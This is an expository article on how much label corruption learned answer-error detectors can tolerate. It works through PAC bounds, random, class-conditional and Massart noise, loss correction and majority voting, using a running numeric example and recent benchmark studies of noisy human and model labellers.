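# How much label corruption a learned error detector can tolerate

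## What an error detector learns from, and what it means to tolerate wrong labels

An error detector is a binary classifier, a program that classifies an answer as "correct" or "incorrect". Developers use detectors to screen the output of language models and to supply the reward when a model learns by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. To build a learned detector, a developer collects answers, obtains a label of "correct" or "incorrect" for each, and runs an algorithm that searches for a rule to fit those labels.

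The labels come from people or from other programs, and both make mistakes. Researchers in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can infer from samples, have worked on this problem since the 1980s. They have found that how much wrong labelling a classifier can tolerate depends heavily on how the wrong labels arise.

### Who supplies the labels

A labeller can make two kinds of mistake. The false-alarm label rate, α, is the share of correct answers that the labeller marks incorrect. The missed-error label rate, β, is the share of incorrect answers that the labeller marks correct. Published work often calls these mistakes "false positives" and "false negatives", but which is which depends on what "positive" means. A false positive is a false alarm if "positive" means "contains an error", but a missed error if it means "accepted".

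Even experts, the most expensive labellers, write answer keys that contain mistakes. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine six benchmarks. The reviewers dropped as defective 86 of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that domain experts wrote. They checked only the questions that one strong model had failed on every attempt, so there may be more defects. In CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, they repaired 29 of the 50 problems and dropped one. Typical faults were a missing assumption or a wrong reference solution. A wrong reference solution causes correct answers to be labelled incorrect.

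People who check answers for errors tend to miss some. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports that first-pass annotators of medical answers miss both major and minor errors that adjudicators later confirm. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a second pass over human annotations, in which a language model proposed errors and people reviewed them. The count of errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so the first pass had missed nearly a quarter of the final total.

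Uneven skill among crowd workers and other non-specialists adds more label errors. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 fluent English speakers over two rounds to compare answers with source documents. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The researchers suspect that the errors came from the length of the documents, some of which ran to tens of thousands of characters. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a re-check of 108 annotations by crowd workers who had passed a qualification task, in which only 45.3% were judged correct. Those workers had to mark the exact faulty passage and name its category, which is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict.

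A rule-based checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a key. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects right ones written in an unexpected form. In one example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the key to a probability problem was 448/15625, and the checker rejected the model's answer of 0.028672, which is the same number. Over 500 maths problems, that checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. Those 52 are 10.4% of all the answers, so α must be higher, because it is a share of the correct answers only. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites results that put α at 7 to 14% on mathematics and at 42 to 65% on general-science questions. The rate also depends heavily on how the checker is configured. The four checkers compared in *Where the Verifier Fails*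 (2026) accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that wrong rejections become more common as the answering model gets stronger.

Language-model judges, which are language models instructed to grade answers, handle odd formats better but accept more wrong answers. On the same 500 maths problems, a judge wrongly rejected 81 answers and wrongly accepted 168. Judges' mistakes also depend on their instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 900 answers to general questions. Under one prompt, the judge had, in effect, to check whether a short reference answer supported everything in the response. Of the 147 answers from one model that the human annotator had accepted, GPT-5.4 marked 144 as false under that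 prompt, mostly because they included a true extra detail that was not in the reference. A prompt about factual correctness cut these false alarms to 40, but GPT-5.4 then missed 17 errors, having missed none under the first prompt.

Gupta and Joshi separate random label errors, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is actually correct, from systematic errors, which follow some other property of the answer, such as its format. Nearly all the errors described above look systematic, but the mathematical results are strongest for random ones, which affects how far any theorem applies in practice.

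### The running example and the 5% bar

The base rate, p, is the share of answers that are actually incorrect. If 500 of 10,000 answers are incorrect, p is 5%. A detector's true error is the probability that its verdict on a new answer differs from the answer's true status.

In the running example, a detector that returns "correct" for everything has a true error of 5% and catches nothing, so a bound on true error is useful only if it is below 5%. Research data usually contain a larger share of errors. In the four benchmarks for which Chen and colleagues list the share of faulty answers, it ranges from 29% to 50%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a theoretical detection task, "Is-It-Valid", with an even mix of valid answers and errors. A constant verdict is wrong half the time on that task, so a true error of 10% is a large improvement there,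 whereas in the running example it is worse than always returning "correct".

Even when a detector's true error is below the bar, that rate doesn't show how many of its mistakes are missed errors and how many are false alarms. A detector with 4% true error might catch only 100 of the 500 errors and raise no false alarms, or catch all 500 and raise 400 false alarms.

A labeller's usefulness also depends on the base rate. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) checked a language-model judge against human labels on 1,853 answers, nearly half of them incorrect. The two agreed 95.3% of the time. In almost all the disagreements, the judge had marked a correct answer incorrect, which it did for 8.5% of the correct answers. Suppose the judge kept that α in the running example and missed no errors. It would mark all 500 real errors and about 808 of the 9,500 correct answers "incorrect", so only 38%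 of its "incorrect" labels would be right. Overall, 91.9% of its labels would be accurate, compared with 95% for a labeller who marked every answer "correct".

The noise rate, η, is the fraction of training examples that are corrupt, about 8.1% in this case. In models where labels flip independently, η is the probability of a flip, or the upper limit of that probability if it varies.

### What a learning guarantee promises

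A learning algorithm chooses a detector from a fixed set of candidates, called the hypothesis class H. For example, a program might record 20 yes-or-no features of each answer, such as whether it contains a date that the source document lacks. Each detector in H has a list of warning features and returns "incorrect" if the answer has at least one of them. There is one detector for each possible list, so H has 2²⁰ members, a little over a million. The detector with an empty list always returns "correct".

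Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means picking the member of H that disagrees with the fewest training labels. For some choices of H this search takes impractically long, so ERM is more a principle than an algorithm.

The standard guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, the chosen detector has a true error below ε. Here ε is the accuracy parameter and δ is the confidence parameter, which allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. The definition in Diochnos (2026), *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, requires the guarantee to hold for every distribution of answers and every true rule in the class under study, with a number of examples that grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Training answers and later answers must come from the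 same distribution. The simplest results also assume that H contains a perfect detector.

With clean labels and a finite class, the number of examples that suffices is

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

To prove the formula, we call a detector bad if its true error is ε or more. A bad detector matches one random clean label with probability at most 1 − ε, so it matches all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad detectors, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound to δ and solving for m gives the formula. ERM on clean data returns a detector that fits every label, so with probability at least 1 − δ its true error is below ε.

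For the million detectors above, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the sum in the brackets is 13.86 + 3.00, so 1,686 labelled answers are enough. At ε = 0.05, only 338 are needed, but the resulting guarantee only matches the base rate. The number of examples depends on the logarithm of the number of detectors, so doubling the features to 40 squares the number of detectors but adds fewer than 1,400 examples at ε = 0.01.

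Many classes are infinite. For example, a detector that compares a score with a threshold has a continuum of possible thresholds. ln|H| is then useless, so the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, is used instead. It is the size of the largest set of answers for which the class can produce every possible pattern of verdicts. If "incorrect" means "score above the threshold", then d = 1, because one answer can receive either verdict, but when two answers have different scores, the class can't label the lower one "incorrect" and the higher one "correct". The 20-feature class has d = 20. Diochnos notes that the sample-size formulas replace ln|H| with a quantity that depends on d, typically with logarithmic factors in the accuracy, so a class with a larger d needs more examples.

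### True error and disagreement rate

The proof above fails if even one label in the sample is wrong. It relies on discarding every detector that contradicts the data, which would then include the perfect detector.

A learner can still measure the disagreement rate, which is how often a detector's verdict differs from the noisy labels. This rate can be far from the true error. In the running example, where the judge mislabels 808 correct answers, the perfect detector disagrees with 8.1% of the judge's labels, and a detector that always returns "correct" disagrees with 13.1%. A detector that copies the judge exactly disagrees with none, but its true error is 8.1%. ERM will pick this copy over the perfect detector if the class contains it, but may still pick the perfect detector if the class is too simple to copy the judge.

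Chen and colleagues measured such a gap. One of their detectors, a language model with a few worked examples in its prompt, agreed with 93.0% of the labels from a language-model judge but only 73.8% of the human-verified labels for the same test. The detector and the labeller were wrong about many of the same answers, which could not be seen from the noisy labels alone.

So a theorem about noisy labels must show that, under some stated assumption about the noise, a detector with a low disagreement rate also has a low true error.

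### How a guarantee degrades

In the mildest case, the learner only needs more data. Wrong labels make good and bad detectors harder to tell apart but don't change which is better, so a larger sample can still distinguish them. The learner can still reach any target error ε, but the number of labels it needs rises steeply as the noise rate approaches one half.

An error floor, the true error that no amount of further data removes under a given noise model, is more serious. Suppose that 3% of the answers in the running example are correct decimals where the key has a fraction, and that the checker rejects all of them. The labels are the same as they would be if those answers were wrong. Given a class that can express the checker's rule, ERM therefore ends up with a detector that rejects them too, and the true error stays at 3% however many more labels come from the same checker. Whether a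 floor is tolerable depends on the base rate. A 3% floor is below the 5% bar, but with a 6% floor the detector has a higher error than a constant output, even though the theorem still holds.

If every label flips with probability one half, the labels are purely random. Every detector then disagrees with them at the same rate, so no algorithm can learn anything from them. Some narrower negative results show only that ERM fails, so a different method might still succeed on the same data.

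### Who decides which labels are wrong?

The same η can lead to any of these outcomes, depending on how the wrong labels arise. Labels may be flipped at random, with one probability for all answers (random classification noise) or separate probabilities for correct and incorrect answers (class-conditional noise). The flip probability may also vary from answer to answer below a cap (Massart noise). Alternatively, an adversary may choose which labels to flip (adversarial label noise), replace whole examples selected at random (malicious noise), or inspect the entire sample before choosing which examples to replace (nasty noise).

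## Labels flipped at random

Label corruption is mildest when the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the answer being labelled. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced the standard model of this, called random classification noise, in which each label flips independently with the same probability η. Its example is a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers but sometimes misses a stash and sometimes accuses an ordinary traveller carrying someone else's contraband.

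The model suits a setting where a reliable process selects the answers and a separate, unreliable process labels them. It requires η below one half, because above that the labels fit the opposite rule better than the correct one.

### Why the ranking of detectors survives

Take a detector with true error err. Its verdict can differ from a noisy label in two ways. Either the detector is wrong and the label is intact, which has probability (1 − η) × err, or the detector is right and the label has flipped, which has probability η × (1 − err). The sum of the two is

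disagreement rate = η + (1 − 2η) × err.

A perfect detector therefore disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. Any other detector disagrees with more of them, and its disagreement grows with its error rate, because 1 − 2η is positive. Noise shrinks the differences between detectors but never changes their order, so with enough data, ERM picks a detector close to the one it would have picked from clean labels. As Diochnos points out, the order stays the same even if H contains no perfect detector, and ERM then approaches the best one available.

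In the running example, suppose that 10% of the labels flip in each direction. Of the 500 real errors, 450 keep the label "incorrect", and 950 of the 9,500 correct answers gain it, so about 68% of the 1,400 answers labeled "incorrect" are correct. ERM still selects the perfect detector over one that always returns "correct", because the perfect detector disagrees with 10% of the labels and the other disagrees with 14%. The real errors have features in common, while the 950 false labels fall on correct answers regardless of their features. If some feature occurs only in incorrect answers, 90% of the answers that have it are labeled "incorrect", compared with 10% of the correct answers.

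The same labels are misleading as test data if a developer takes them at face value. The perfect detector flags 500 answers, but only 450 of them are among the 1,400 labeled "incorrect", so it appears to catch only 32% of the errors. A developer who knows η can correct the overall error rate by solving the formula for err. For example, a measured disagreement rate of 11.6% means a true error rate of (0.116 − 0.1)/0.8, or 2%.

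### How many noisy labels are enough

Suppose H is finite and contains a perfect detector, and let η_b be an upper bound on the noise rate, itself below one half. Angluin and Laird proved that ERM returns a detector with true error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of labels satisfies

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²).

The proof starts from the disagreement formula, which implies that a bad detector, one with true error of ε or more, has a disagreement rate at least ε(1 − 2η) above the perfect detector's. If the sample estimate of every detector's disagreement rate is off by less than half of that gap, every bad detector will have a higher disagreement rate on the sample than the perfect one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, says that the chance of one estimate being off by ξ or more is at most 2e^(−2mξ²).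 Setting ξ to half the gap and requiring this chance to be at most δ/|H| gives the formula for m, since the |H| chances then add up to at most δ.

The table applies the theorem to the class of 2²⁰ detectors from the running example, with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and η_b equal to η. The third column gives the difference in disagreement rate between the perfect detector and one with a true error of 1%. The sample has to be large enough to reveal this difference.

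| η | 1/(1 − 2η)² | Gap to detect (percentage points) | Sufficient labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 351,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 548,000 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 0.2 | 8.8 million |
| 0.49 | 2,500 | 0.02 | 878 million |

The number of labels needed rises only slightly from clean labels to 10% noise, but steeply over the last few percentage points before 50%. The 351,000 in the first row is about 200 times the 1,686 labels that sufficed in the clean case, not because of noise but because this proof estimates every disagreement rate separately, which makes its bound grow as 1/ε² rather than 1/ε. Angluin and Laird mention that Laird later found a bound that grows only as 1/ε. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* generalises his result, showing that for a fixed noise rate, ERM needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

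Under random flips, there is no error floor at any η below one half, as long as H contains a perfect detector. A detector can get well below the 5% bar from labels that are wrong 40% of the time, so the noise can be much more common than the errors. Angluin and Laird report that the classes learnable from a finite number of noisy examples are exactly those with finite VC dimension, the same classes that are learnable from clean labels.

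The noise rate doesn't have to be constant over time. In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998), Kearns considered an adversary who fixes in advance a separate flip probability for the first example, the second and so on, keeping the running average at or below η. This covers a reviewer who mislabels everything for an hour. Kearns proved that efficient learning is possible in this model whenever it is possible with a constant rate. Shuffling the examples before learning spreads the burst of mistakes evenly over the sample, which works because the timing of the mistakes doesn't depend on the answers.

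### Estimating the noise rate

ERM doesn't use η, but the number of labels it needs depends on η. Knowing only that η is below one half isn't enough to determine whether half a million labels will do or a billion are needed, so the theorem assumes an upper bound η_b.

Angluin and Laird showed how to get such a bound from the noisy data. The perfect detector has the lowest disagreement rate in the class, and that rate is η, so the lowest rate observed in a large sample estimates η. But how large the sample must be again depends on η, so their procedure starts by guessing a bound of 1/4. In round r, the learner draws at least 2^(2r+3) ln(2^(r+1)|H|/δ) fresh labels, enough to estimate every detector's disagreement rate to within 2^(−(r+2)). It stops if the lowest observed rate is below the current guess by more than that margin. Otherwise, it raises the guess to 3/8, then 7/16 and so on, halving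 the distance to one half each time.

For the running class with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first round takes 584 labels and accepts the guess of 0.25 if some detector disagrees with fewer than 12.5% of them, which may or may not happen. The second round takes 2,425 labels and accepts 0.375 if the lowest disagreement rate is below 31.25%, which it will be if the estimates are within their margins. The whole search uses about 3,000 labels, less than 1% of the 548,000 in the table. But a loose bound increases the number of labels needed later, because η_b = 0.375 makes the noise factor 16 instead of 1.6. Diochnos proves that the bound is at least a quarter as far from one half as the true η is, so a loose bound can raise the sample size at most 16-fold.

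The method depends on H containing a perfect detector and on the flips being random. If the best detector in H has a true error of 3%, its disagreement rate at η = 0.1 is 12.4%, so the learner overestimates the noise. Underestimating the noise is more dangerous. If H contains an exact copy of the labeller, the estimated noise rate is zero, whatever share of the labels is wrong. A low estimate is therefore evidence that the labels are good only if there is a separate reason to think the mistakes are random.

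### Different rates for correct and incorrect answers

Real labellers rarely mislabel correct and incorrect answers at the same rate. Class-conditional noise allows for this by flipping the labels of correct answers with probability α and those of incorrect answers with probability β, regardless of the answers' features.

Let p(x) be the probability that an answer with features x is incorrect. The features may leave some doubt, so p(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An answer with features x gets the label "incorrect" if it is incorrect and the labeller notices, with probability (1 − β)p(x), or if it is correct and the labeller raises a false alarm, with probability α(1 − p(x)). The noisy probability of an "incorrect" label is therefore

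q(x) = α + (1 − α − β)p(x).

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a more general version of this relation and its inverse, p(x) = (q(x) − α)/(1 − α − β). When α + β = 1, the inverse does not exist, because q(x) equals α for every answer and the labels carry no information about which answers are incorrect. When the sum exceeds 1, answers that are more likely to be incorrect are less likely to be labelled incorrect. The limit of one half on a single noise rate therefore becomes the condition α + β < 1, so one rate can be far above one half if the other is low enough.

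To minimise true error, a detector should return "incorrect" when p(x) is above one half. Substituting p(x) = 1/2 into the formula for q(x) shows that, with noisy labels, the equivalent rule is to return "incorrect" when q(x) is above (1 + α − β)/2. If α = β, this threshold is one half, as it is for clean labels, so a learner can ignore the noise; otherwise it has to move the threshold.

Consider a reviewer who misses 60% of errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct answers, so that β = 0.6 and α = 0.05. The sum is 0.65, well within the limit. Suppose also that the features fully determine whether an answer is correct, so p(x) is always 0 or 1. Then q(x) is 0.05 for correct answers and 0.4 for incorrect ones. Both are below one half, so plain ERM learns to label every answer "correct", including the real errors. The shifted threshold is (1 + 0.05 − 0.6)/2 = 0.225, which lies between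 0.05 and 0.4 and so separates the two groups perfectly.

Counting the labels gives the same result. The reviewer marks 200 of the 500 errors "incorrect" and 300 "correct", and marks 475 correct answers "incorrect". The perfect detector disagrees with 300 + 475 = 775 labels. The detector that always returns "correct" disagrees with only 200 + 475 = 675, so ERM selects it over the perfect detector, and more labels from the same reviewer make this outcome more certain. In general, missing an error changes the expected number of disagreements by 1 − 2β, which is negative once β exceeds one half, so ERM then favors detectors that miss errors.

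*Label Noise* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a learner can often ignore label noise and train as if the labels were clean. But the paper's theorem for the case where the features fully determine whether an answer is correct requires that each class keep its right label more often than it receives any wrong one. The reviewer above does not meet this condition for incorrect answers. The 5% error floor in this example therefore comes from plain ERM, and a different method removes it with the same labels.

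Even when flip rates are equal, the threshold needs correcting if the developer cares more about one kind of mistake. To flag every answer with at least a 20% chance of being incorrect, a detector trained on clean labels needs a threshold of 0.2. With 10% flips in both directions, that threshold becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26. Menon and colleagues prove that one half is the only threshold that equal flip rates leave unchanged.

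### Correcting the loss

Shifting the threshold requires a learner that estimates probabilities. An alternative is to change the loss, the penalty that training assigns to each verdict. According to Menon and colleagues, Natarajan and colleagues (2013) gave a simple noise-corrected version of any loss for class-conditional noise. Write L_inc for the penalty that the detector's output would get if the answer were really incorrect, and L_cor for the penalty if it were correct. The corrected penalties are

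- for a label of "incorrect": [(1 − α)L_inc − βL_cor] / (1 − α − β)
- for a label of "correct": [(1 − β)L_cor − αL_inc] / (1 − α − β).

These are unbiased, meaning that their average over the labeller's mistakes equals the penalty under the true label. For an incorrect answer, the average weights the first line by 1 − β and the second by β. The L_cor terms cancel, and the coefficient of L_inc is [(1 − α)(1 − β) − αβ]/(1 − α − β), which equals 1.

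Suppose the uncorrected penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.6, the corrected penalties are:

| Reviewer's label | Detector returns "incorrect" | Detector returns "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| "incorrect" | −1.71 | 2.71 |
| "correct" | 1.14 | −0.14 |

Over the 10,000 answers, the penalties add up to 0 for the perfect detector and 500 for the detector that always returns "correct". These totals equal the number of real mistakes each detector makes, even though the learner was never told which answers are incorrect. Researchers have since applied the same algebra to rewards from noisy verifiers.

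The drawback is higher variance. A single penalty can now lie anywhere from −1.71 to 2.71, a range 4.43 times as wide as before. In Hoeffding's inequality, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the range, so the same bound requires about 20 times as many examples with this reviewer's labels as with clean ones. When both flip rates equal η, the range is 1/(1 − 2η), and its square is the noise factor in Angluin and Laird's theorem.

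### Wrong values for α and β

Both corrections require the flip rates, α and β. If the data include some answers that are certainly correct and others that are certainly incorrect, the lowest value of q(x) is α and the highest is 1 − β. In the example, these values are 0.05 and 0.4, so α is 0.05 and β is 0.6. Without such clear cases, the developer can't tell from the noisy labels alone whether the labeller was careless or the answers were hard to judge.

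The other option is to have experts re-check a random sample, but when errors are rare, this measures the missed-error rate β less precisely than α. If 5% of answers are wrong, a sample of 1,000 contains about 950 correct answers and 50 errors. The correct answers are enough to estimate an α of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. With only 50 errors, the standard error for a β of 0.6 is about 7 points.

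How much an inaccurate estimate matters depends on how ambiguous the answers are. Suppose the features leave no doubt about which answers are correct, and the developer has the right α but believes that β is 0.3 instead of 0.6. The threshold becomes 0.375, which still lies between 0.05 and 0.4, so the detector remains perfect. If the developer believes that β is 0.2, the threshold is 0.425, and the detector returns "correct" for everything. When the features leave some doubt, a smaller error in the estimate is enough to cause mistakes. With a threshold of 0.375, the detector flags an answer only if p(x) exceeds 0.93, so it passes many answers that are probably incorrect.

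The corrected loss, applied to right and wrong verdicts as above, has the same tolerance, because minimising it is equivalent to using the shifted threshold. But its totals no longer reliably estimate true error. With β set to 0.3, the penalties total 231 for the perfect detector and 269 for the constant detector, so the developer would conclude that a perfect detector makes 231 mistakes. The gap between the two detectors has shrunk from 500 to 38, though ERM still selects the right one given enough data.

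### What several labellers can fix

A developer can also reduce the noise at its source by having several people label each answer and taking the majority label. If five labellers are each independently wrong 20% of the time, the probability that at least three are wrong, and so the majority is wrong, is 10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵, or about 5.8%.

When few answers are incorrect, many of the "incorrect" labels are wrong even after a majority vote. A single labeller with a 20% error rate in both directions marks 2,300 of the 10,000 answers "incorrect", and 83% of those labels are wrong. A majority vote of five such labellers marks about 1,021, and 54% of those labels are still wrong.

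For training, it can be better to spend the money on labelling new answers than on relabelling the same ones. Taking the majority of five labels lowers η from 0.2 to 0.058, which lowers the noise factor 1/(1 − 2η)² from 2.8 to 1.3. The theorem then requires a little less than half as many answers, but each answer needs five labels instead of one, so the total number of labels is about 2.3 times higher. Repeated labelling makes more sense when answers are scarce, or for a test set, where a developer wants to know whether particular answers are correct.

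Majority voting can make labels worse when one kind of mistake is very common. If five reviewers each miss 60% of errors, a majority of them will miss a given error 68% of the time. The cutoff for the vote should therefore be shifted, by the same logic as the shifted threshold. If two "incorrect" marks out of five are enough to label an answer "incorrect", the missed-error rate drops to 34%, and the false-alarm rate also falls, from 5% to 2.3%. Both rates are then below one half, and plain ERM works again when the features fully determine the true label.

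All of this assumes that labellers make mistakes independently. If five graders use the same faulty answer key, they all reject the same correct answers, and the last four labels add nothing to the first. Partial overlap also raises the error rate. Suppose each labeller is wrong 20% of the time, but half of those mistakes are on the same tenth of the answers, which every labeller gets wrong. The majority of five is then wrong 11% of the time instead of 5.8%, and adding more labellers can't bring the rate below 10%.

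Chen and colleagues trained annotators who were individually right 77% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every answer, two who agreed would have been right about 92% of the time. They were right 89% of the time, which suggests that they shared some mistakes. Agreement between labellers is weak evidence of accuracy unless there is some reason to expect them to make mistakes on different answers.

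### Where the data suffice but computation fails

The sample-size theorem gives the number of labels ERM needs, but not the computing time its search takes. For the 20-feature class, a program can try all million lists of warning features. For 200 features there are 2²⁰⁰ lists, and no known shortcut works in every case. Angluin and Laird proved that minimising disagreements is NP-hard for conjunctions, rules of the form "all of these features are present". Searching for the best list of warning features is the same problem with presence and absence swapped, since an answer passes only if all the listed features are absent. NP-hard means that a fast method for this search would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

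A detector with low true error is enough, even if another detector has fewer disagreements with the labels. Angluin and Laird gave a fast algorithm for a family of rules that includes conjunctions, and it also works for lists of warning features. It tests the features one at a time. If a feature is on the true list, every answer that has it is incorrect, so a fraction η of those answers carry the label "correct". If a feature also occurs in many correct answers, the fraction is noticeably higher. The learner keeps the features whose fraction is close to η and ignores those too rare to matter. With 200 features, that takes 200 estimates instead of a search through 2²⁰⁰ lists.

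Most training programs avoid the search in another way. Instead of minimising the number of disagreements, they minimise a convex loss, a penalty whose minimum is easy to find. This can lose the guarantee. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio that, even with equal flip rates, minimising a common type of convex loss over linear rules can produce a classifier little better than random guessing. The disagreement formula carries over only to losses whose penalties under the two possible labels add up to a constant, and most convex losses lack this property. The problem arises when the class of rules is too restricted, and Menon and colleagues show that with a rich enough class, minimising a suitable convex loss on the noisy labels does lead to the right verdicts.

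Kearns found a general reason why some algorithms tolerate noise. In the statistical query model, a learner queries the probability of an event, such as "the answer has feature 7 and is incorrect", and receives an estimate within a stated tolerance. It never receives individual examples. Kearns proved that any class efficiently learnable in this way is also efficiently learnable from randomly flipped labels, for every η below one half.

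The proof shows how to answer such questions from noisy data. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 answers have feature 7 and 150 of those are incorrect. With a flip rate of η = 0.1, we expect 135 of the 150 incorrect answers and 5 of the 50 correct ones to be labelled "incorrect", for a total of 140. Subtracting the 20 flips expected if all 200 answers were correct, then dividing by 1 − 2η = 0.8, recovers the true count of 150. If η is unknown, the learner runs the algorithm with each value in a grid and keeps the detector that agrees best with a large noisy sample.

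The grid of η values has to be finer when noise is heavy. Kearns's analysis requires the error in the estimate of η to be at most proportional to (1 − 2η)². Using 0.11 when η is 0.1 changes the multiplier 1/(1 − 2η) by under 3%, but using 0.495 when η is 0.49 doubles it.

Nearly every class that researchers know how to learn efficiently from clean labels is also learnable from statistical queries. The notable exception is the class of parity functions, which return "incorrect" when an odd number of the features on some unknown list are present. For example, two sign errors in a calculation cancel out, so the final sign is wrong only if the steps that feed the result contain an odd number of them, and the learner isn't given the list of those steps.

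Parity is easy to learn from clean labels. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, and about as many independent equations as there are features are enough to determine which features the parity uses. Flipping labels at random breaks this method because one false equation can change the whole solution. With 20 features and 10% noise, all the equations in a batch of 20 are true about 12% of the time, so a learner can try one batch after another. With 200 features, a batch needs about 200 equations, and the chance that all of them are true is less than one in a billion.

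Under Angluin and Laird's theorem, about 4.4 million noisy labels contain enough information to find the answer for 200 features at ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 10% noise, but there is no known practical way to extract it. Kearns proved that statistical queries can't do so when all combinations of features are equally likely. The answer to any one query is then almost the same for nearly every possible list, so no polynomial number of queries with reasonable tolerances can find the right one. The proof needs no unproven assumption, but it covers only algorithms that work through such queries. Whether some other efficient algorithm can learn parity from noisy labels is still open. Diochnos notes that most researchers believe there is none, and that several cryptographic systems rely on the problem being hard.

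## Flip rates that vary from example to example

Labellers make more mistakes on answers that are hard to check than on easy ones. A reviewer who almost never misjudges one-line sums may misjudge long proofs a third of the time. The two models in the previous section leave this out, because their flip probabilities depend at most on whether the answer is correct.

Under Massart noise, each answer x has its own flip probability, η(x). These probabilities are unknown, but none exceeds a cap η below one half. Random classification noise is the special case in which every answer has the same flip probability. The name Massart noise comes from Massart and Nédélec's 2006 paper *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, though Sloan had defined an equivalent model in 1988.

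The cap in Massart noise applies to every kind of answer, so labellers can find some kinds harder than others but cannot be usually wrong about any of them. A checker that rejects every correct decimal has a flip probability of 1 on those answers, so it breaks the cap however rare they are. A reviewer who misses 60% of errors also breaks it.

### Random offers to an adversary

Equivalently, the model can be described as a coin toss for each training example, with probability η of heads. On heads, an adversary who knows the right verdict may flip the label or leave it alone. With a cap of η = 0.4, an adversary who flips every label it can on a certain kind of answer produces a flip rate of 40% there, and one who flips a quarter of them produces 10%. Because the coin determines which labels can be flipped, the adversary can't concentrate the whole budget of flips on a few answers.

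Diochnos uses the term malicious classification noise for a slightly stronger version of Massart noise, in which the adversary can also take earlier examples and flips into account, so the labels are no longer independent of one another. Any guarantee that holds against this adversary also holds under Massart noise.

### Why ERM still succeeds

A right verdict on answer x disagrees with the label with probability η(x), and a wrong verdict with probability 1 − η(x). Each wrong verdict therefore adds 1 − 2η(x) to the chance of disagreement, which is at least 1 − 2η. Averaging over all answers gives

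disagreement rate ≥ OPT + (1 − 2η) × err,

where err is the detector's true error and OPT is the perfect detector's disagreement rate, which equals the average of η(x). The perfect detector still has the lowest disagreement rate, for any cap below one half.

The ranking of the other detectors can change, however, which never happens when all labels flip at the same rate. Suppose one detector is wrong on 2% of answers, all of which have labels that flip 40% of the time. Its disagreement rate is 0.2 × 2%, or 0.4 percentage points, above OPT. Another detector is wrong on 1% of answers, but their labels never flip, so its disagreement rate is 1 percentage point above OPT. ERM ranks the first detector as better, although its true error is twice the second's.

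This matters if H contains no perfect detector. Even with unlimited data, ERM can then choose a detector whose true error is up to 1/(1 − 2η) times that of the best detector in H. With a cap of 0.4 the factor is 5, so if the best detector in H has a true error of 1%, ERM may choose one with 5%, which is no better than always returning "correct" in the running example. Menon and colleagues prove a general inequality with the same factor, relating excess error on clean labels to excess error on noisy ones.

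When flip rates vary from answer to answer, any threshold other than one half needs a different correction for each answer. A threshold of 0.2 stays at 0.2 if the label never flips but becomes 0.44 if it flips 40% of the time, so a developer who wants a cautious detector would need to know every answer's flip probability.

### How many labels ERM needs

If H is finite and contains a perfect detector, Angluin and Laird's sample size for random flips is also enough here. This result is due to Sloan, and Diochnos gives a proof. If the adversary accepted every offer, the result would be random classification noise, and with that many labels the perfect detector would very probably disagree with fewer of them than any bad detector would. The proof then restores, one at a time, the labels that the adversary left alone. Each restoration removes one disagreement from the perfect detector's count.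 It also removes one from a bad detector's count if that detector is right about the answer, and adds one if it is wrong. The perfect detector's lead therefore stays the same or grows by two. For the class of a million detectors, with ε = 0.01 and a cap of 0.4, the same 8.8 million labels are enough.

For classes of VC dimension d, *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) gives a sharper bound, in which ERM needs about d/(ε(1 − 2η)) examples, up to logarithmic factors, to get within ε of OPT. To reach a true error of ε, a developer has to reduce the excess disagreement to ε(1 − 2η), which puts a second factor of 1 − 2η in the denominator. For a fixed cap η, the number of examples still grows only as d/ε, as it does with clean labels.

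This advantage disappears as the cap approaches one half. According to *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, once 1 − 2η falls below √(d/n), where n is the number of labels, the excess disagreement shrinks only as √(d/n). With d = 20 and 200,000 labels, this happens at caps above 0.495.

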